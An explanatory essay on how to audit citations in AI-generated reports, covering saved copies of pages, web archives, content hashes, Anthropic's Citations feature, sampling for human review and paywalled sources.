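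If a reader only wants to confirm who played the Joker, the Ledger article is enough, however the model found it. Whether the model relied on a source matters more when the reader treats the citation as an account of the research. Suppose a model has learned the 30% fall from an old press release and searches for a page that agrees. It may cite an outdated copy of the agency page even after the agency has revised the figure to 18%. Three such links would look like the basis for the conclusion, even though the model chose them to match a figure it already had.

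AI companies encourage readers to think that a cited source was used to produce the answer. In its documentation, OpenAI says that its citation data marks where in a response the sources "were used". A reader can't confirm that from the answer and the cited page.

### Pages that the system visited but did not cite

The list of sources can also be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared search logs with citations in about 14,000 real conversations from LMArena, a website where people compare models. Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable source in 92% of answers and fetched no pages in 34%.

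GPT-4o looked much better because its logged pages and its cited pages almost always matched. Strauss and colleagues suspect that the log omitted pages the model read but didn't cite. About 7% of the links it cited were also missing from the log.

These are old models, and a page in a search log may not have contributed to the answer. People also read more than they cite. Leaving pages out misleads readers when the uncited pages disagree with the cited ones. Suppose an agent reads ten pages on the heart medicine. Four report a 30% fall in admissions, and six report little or no change. If the agent cites only the four, every link works and every claim has support, but readers don't learn about the other six.

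An auditor could find this only by looking at the other six, which requires a full record of what the agent fetched. Some systems may now provide one. A developer's test notes, *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, describe a list in OpenAI's API of "all URLs consulted, not just cited".

### When the source is wrong

A correct answer can still have bad citations. All ten models in CITETRACE answered that ordinary fish-oil supplements contain negligible vitamin A. All six citations from the two Claude models passed the fidelity check, but both of Gemini 3 Flash's failed.

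A model can also correctly cite a document that contains false information, as Wallat and colleagues point out. In the earlier example, the health agency's table mistakenly reported a 10% fall as 30%. The model's claim is then false, even though the link opens, the claim matches the page, the publisher is suitable, and the model may have relied on the page as its citation implies.

Finding the error takes a separate fact check against evidence that doesn't come from the agency page. The auditor has to trace the number to the published trial report and compare the counts. Searching for other pages that give the same figure could make the wrong number seem more reliable, because every news article that copied the agency's table would agree with it.

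## What would a meaningful automated check require?

To judge whether a source supports a claim, an auditor needs the text the AI system had when it wrote the claim. Six months later, the link may lead to a revised page, a CAPTCHA or a homepage. Asking the AI system the same question again may not recover the source either. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent sets of 200 questions about bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins to Perplexity, SearchGPT and Gemini every day for nine days. Each website's share of citations varied considerably between runs, although most of the cited pages seemed not to have changed.

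A meaningful check therefore has to begin when the AI system writes the citation, with a record that a later audit can use.

### What the AI system should save as it writes

| What to save | Problem it helps to catch |
|---|---|
| The claim and the sentences around it | The judge model can't tell what "it" or "the drug" refers to |
| The address requested and the address reached | A redirect led to the homepage or another document |
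| The time | The auditor compares the claim with an earlier or later version |
| The country, language and login status | The page shows one price in Britain and another elsewhere |
| The page as the system received it | The page changed later, or never supported the claim |
| The exact passage relied on, with the text around it | The judge reads the wrong part of a long page, or misses a qualification |

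A program can search the saved page for the quoted passage. If the passage isn't there, either the model has misquoted its source or the system has saved something other than the source, such as a consent notice. The system can run this test without a judge model, before anyone reads the report.

The record also makes fabricated links easier to recognise. A system can't save a page that never existed, so an invented address will have either no saved page or a saved page without the passage. Either is stronger evidence of invention than a missing archive snapshot. However, the record can't prove that the passage shaped the answer.

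### Keeping a copy that other people can trust

If only the AI company holds the saved page, outside auditors have to trust that nobody has changed it. An independent archive can hold a second copy, and Perma.cc, the service that grew out of the Harvard study, makes one on request. The Practice's *Pausing the Internet* (2019) describes how Perma.cc downloads the page's code, images and other files, and stores copies at Harvard and in other countries. When a reader opens the record, the service reassembles the page under a banner that gives the date and time of capture. Perma.cc promises that neither the content nor the address of a saved record will change.

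An archived copy is only useful if the service saved the right page. If a website shows the archive's program a CAPTCHA, the archive may permanently save that instead. Perma.cc lets users review and delete a new record, but nobody can inspect thousands of pages saved by an AI system. Searching each archived copy for the cited passage would catch most of these mistakes. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) also found that copies in the archives it tested may differ from what ordinary readers saw, which is another reason to keep the text the AI system received.

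The Memento protocol, an extension of HTTP that most public web archives support, helps auditors find existing archived copies of a page. A program requests the page with a preferred date, and the archive returns a snapshot and its capture date. A program can also request a list of all the snapshots of an address, and services called aggregators combine these lists from many archives.

The closest snapshot may still be months too early or too late. Parts of a single archived page can also come from different times. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes an Internet Archive copy of the NPR homepage that combined a page captured at 9:49 with a logo captured three minutes later. The gap can be as long as several years. If the fictional health agency published its figures on the heart medicine as an image of a chart,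 an archive could show the unrevised text beside the revised chart.

### What does a guaranteed quotation prove?

Some AI systems can record the passage automatically. With Anthropic's Citations feature, a developer supplies documents and a question, and the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. Claude can then attach one or more of those sentences to each claim in its answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Citations*, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The answer "green" comes with a citation to characters 0 to 20, the first sentence and the space after it. For a PDF, the citation gives page numbers instead.

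Claude outputs a reference to a location, and the software copies the text found there, so Claude doesn't retype the quotation. In a May 2026 version of the documentation, Anthropic guaranteed that citations would contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". A later version omits that sentence but describes the same mechanism. The developer Simon Willison points out that a user can confirm that the quoted text came from the document.

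A claim can be wrong even when its citation quotes the source exactly. Suppose an agency's page about a drug reads, "Admissions fell by 30%. This result applies only to patients over 75." Claude might write that the drug cut hospital admissions by 30% and cite the first sentence. The quotation would be exact and the location correct, but the claim would be too broad. An automated judge that received only the quotation would probably accept the claim, so the check has to include the surrounding text.

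The guarantee also applies only to the documents the developer supplied. In Anthropic's example, the developer adds the description "This is a trustworthy document." Claude receives the description, but the feature doesn't check whether it is true. The document could be outdated or come from the wrong website.

Some claims may have no citation. The feature can't cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text, so it couldn't cite a number that appears only in a chart. Anthropic tells developers who extract particular facts to check that each one has a value and a citation, because the system doesn't guarantee either.

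When Anthropic (2025) announced the feature, it quoted a customer, the financial AI company Endex, as saying that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. The fall to zero is plausible for invented sources, since the software can cite only documents it has received. But the figure doesn't measure how often the quoted passages supported the claims.

### How the later audit works

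With a saved page and passage, an auditor can separate errors that the AI system made from changes that happened later. The audit has five steps:

1. Fetch the live page and classify what arrived. The program should retry refusals and suspicious replies in a browser. This keeps a CAPTCHA from passing as a working citation or counting as evidence that the page has changed.
2. Confirm that it is the same document by comparing its title, publisher, date and final address with the saved record. This catches redirects and reused addresses, such as the New York City Council page that came to show a different politician.
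3. Look for the saved passage on the live page, and compare the text around it in case a new notice qualifies or withdraws the result.
4. Judge whether the saved page supports the claim, and then separately whether the live page does.
5. Record both verdicts and the passages behind them. If the program could not obtain usable text, record "could not be checked" and the reason.

If only the saved page supports the claim, the citation was sound when the AI system wrote it, and the author can add a link to the saved copy. If neither page supports it, the AI system made the mistake. If only the live page supports it, perhaps because the agency added the figure later, a reader can now verify the claim, but the AI system can't have taken it from the page it saved.

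#### Using hashes to detect changes

A content hash can speed up the third step. If two versions of a passage have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. An auditor who checks a report every month can then reuse the old verdict on that passage, as long as the surrounding text hasn't changed either. If the hashes differ, the change may still be trivial, so the judge has to read the passage again.

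Hashing a whole page produces many false alarms. Sielinski used hashes to test whether changes to the cited pages could explain why the AI systems' citations varied. The running site runnersworld.com counted as changed every day after the first. Sielinski suspects timestamps, advertisements or similar details were responsible. The counting rule may also have contributed, because a site counted as changed if any of its cited pages had a new hash. If an AI system cited 50 pages from a site, and each had a 3% chance of changing on a given day, the site would count as changed on 78% of days.

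The hashes of archived pages often change too, even though the pages are supposed to stay fixed. In a 2023 study, Aturban and colleagues downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days. They hashed everything on each page, including images and style sheets, and 88.45% of the pages produced more than one hash. About one in six of those produced a different hash every time. Common reasons included banners the archives had added, scripts that behaved differently on each visit, and images the archive took from a different date.

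A hash is more reliable for a file that the auditor has saved, because it shows whether the file has changed since. Someone other than the file's owner should keep a copy of the hash, because a person who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash. Aturban and colleagues describe a dispute in which a US television host claimed that someone had tampered with old posts on her blog or with their archived copies. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies, but an independent record would have strengthened its case.

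### One hundred citations

Suppose an AI report contains 100 citations, and an auditor checks them six months later, first with a simple link-checking program and then with the full procedure.

| What the full procedure found | Citations | Returned a 200 | Returned an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saved page and the live page both support the claim | 52 | 47 | 5 |
| The saved page supports it, but the live page no longer does | 5 | 5 | 0 |
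| The saved page supports it, but the live page is gone | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The saved page supports only part of the claim | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| The saved page doesn't mention the claim | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| The saved page contradicts the claim | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The AI system invented the address | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Could not be checked | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | **100** | **83** | **17** |

Of the 83 links that the link check reports as working, only 53 fully supported their claims when the AI system wrote the report, and 47 still do. Of the 17 it reports as broken, eight fully supported their claims at first, and five of those eight still open in a browser.

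The full procedure finds 29 citations that were faulty from the start: nine partly support their claims, 15 give no support, three contradict their claims, and two have invented addresses. The link check flags three of the 29. It passes one of the invented addresses because the website returns its homepage for missing pages.

The score depends on how the auditor counts the ten citations that could not be checked.

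| Scoring rule | Calculation | Support when written |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the ten | 61 of 90 | 68% |
| Count the ten as failures | 61 of 100 | 61% |
| Count the ten as supported | 71 of 100 | 71% |

The most informative result is that 61 citations were fully supported, 29 were not, and ten are unknown. If the judge made no mistakes, the share of fully supported citations was therefore between 61% and 71%.

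Leaving out unchecked citations can also make the worse AI system look better. Suppose a second system often cites articles behind paywalls. Of its 100 citations, 45 have support, 15 don't and 40 could not be checked. Its score on the checked citations is 45 out of 60, or 75%, higher than the first system's 68%. But the true share of its citations that have support could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, so the audit doesn't show which system is better. If evaluators published only the 75%, a developer could raise a system's score by having it cite pages that evaluators can't open.

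### Paywalls, blocked archives and copyright

News articles are becoming harder to check because many publishers limit archives' access to them. Nieman Lab found that more than 340 local news sites in the United States limit the Internet Archive's access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that European media do the same. Fortune (2026) explains that the publishers worry AI companies will train models on archived copies of their articles. Some publishers also block AI companies directly. The Financial Times blocks programs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and the Internet Archive from its paywalled articles, according to a Nieman Lab report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

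The digital rights group EFF notes that archived copies are often the only reliable record of how a story originally appeared. Publishers that block archives may therefore make it harder to show that an AI system misquoted them.

An AI company that has permission to read an article could save the cited passage and give auditors access to it. Auditors could also read the article through a library subscription. Publishing a full copy would make checking easier, but it could infringe the publisher's copyright and would let readers avoid the paywall. Saving a paragraph and a hash of the article's text involves less copying, although the law on this varies by country and use. The paragraph might omit a qualification made elsewhere in the article.

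Some pages show different content to different visitors, so a page that differs from the saved copy may not have changed. For example, a price page might show £400 to visitors in Britain and another amount to an auditor in Canada. The auditor should reload the page with the country and language in the saved record. If that isn't possible, the saved copy can still show whether the citation was sound when the AI system wrote it, but the current version counts as unchecked.

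### Is full checking too expensive?

The strongest practical argument for link checks is that they are cheap enough to run on every citation. The full procedure requires storage, browser visits and at least one call to a judge model for every claim-source pair. Checking everything this way may be unrealistic for a company whose AI system produces millions of answers a day.

Checking a single report, however, doesn't take much computing. Fetching 100 pages one at a time would take about ten minutes at the average speed in Zhang's simulation, which used a browser only for suspicious pages. The test by Leung and colleagues suggests that the judge doesn't have to be the most expensive model.

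Human review costs far more. If a person needs five minutes per citation, reviewing 10,000 citations takes 833 hours. But estimating the overall share with support requires only a random sample. Sielinski gives the standard formula for the width of a 95% confidence interval, where *p* is the share and *n* is the sample size:

width = 3.92 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If about 60% of the citations have support, a sample of 369 gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way. Reviewing that sample takes about 31 hours. The required sample is almost the same for a million citations as for 10,000. An auditor who can accept a margin of 10 points either way needs to review only about 93 citations, which takes just under eight hours.

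The formula assumes that the citations are independent, but faulty ones tend to cluster in certain answers. It is therefore better to check a few citations from each of many reports than every citation in a handful. The auditor should also choose the sample size in advance. In Sielinski's data, the interval for SearchGPT sometimes narrowed and then widened as the sample grew, so someone who stopped sampling while it was narrow would have been too confident.

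A random sample is a poor way to find rare but dangerous errors. If ten of 10,000 citations are attached to a wrong drug dose, a sample of 369 has about a 31% chance of including any of them. Auditors should therefore also check the most consequential claims, such as medical doses, legal deadlines, accusations against people, and figures that a report's conclusion depends on.

Pooling the results of these priority checks with those of a random sample can distort the overall failure rate. Suppose an auditor checks all 1,000 high-stakes citations in a collection of 10,000 and finds 400 without support, then checks a random 200 of the other 9,000 and finds 40. The pooled failure rate is 440 out of 1,200, or 37%. But the 40 failures in the random sample represent about 1,800 among the other 9,000 citations, so the overall rate is about 2,200 out of 10,000, or 22%. The Harvard study's figure of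 more than 70% for law journals was too high for the same reason.

When a judge model checks every citation, people should still review a random sample of its verdicts, including claims it passed. If they review only the claims it rejected, the auditor can't estimate how many faulty citations the judge missed or correct the total number of faulty citations for its errors.

### When is a link check enough?

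A link check is reasonable when someone has already confirmed that the sources support the claims and the only remaining task is to find broken links. A law journal could run one every month on its old articles and replace dead links with saved copies. The check would miss pages that had changed, so the journal would still need to compare some passages from time to time.

A link check can also be enough for links that only direct readers to a page, such as a software project's homepage. The check should test the final address and the page's title as well as the status code.

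An AI company can use link checks to catch some invented addresses before showing an answer. But it should report the result as the percentage of links that work, because "95% of citations verified" would suggest that someone had compared the claims with their sources.

### What readers need to see

Readers can use the results of a check only if they can see what it tested. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (2026), Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools for their own work, then interviewed them. Most participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The group was too small to show how common each problem is, but the sessions show in detail where checking goes wrong.

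One researcher followed a link to a missing page, another reached a different page from the one cited, and a third received invented references. One answer listed 33 sources but cited no more than five in its text, which made it hard to tell what the others were for.

Finding a claim in the right document was also difficult. The tools only occasionally gave its exact location. One researcher searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then removed the word "theory" and found the passage. For others, searching failed because the tool had reworded the source or because they couldn't remember the source's exact wording. Tools would remove much of this work by showing the source's own words beside the claim, with the surrounding text and a link to that part of the page.

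The researchers mainly checked information that was central to their work, and six postponed checking until they needed to use what they had found. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that new researchers may never reach that point. None of the Gemini users tried its double-check function. Readers are therefore more likely to notice a warning that appears next to the claim than one they have to request.

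Visible verdicts can also make readers less careful. One researcher checked a quotation from ChatGPT, found it accurate and didn't check the next two. Another rejected a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. A green tick beside a citation could have a similar effect if it meant only that the link had opened. More specific labels would be safer, such as "Link opened on 3 March; claim not checked", "Source supports this only for patients over 75" or "We could not read this page".
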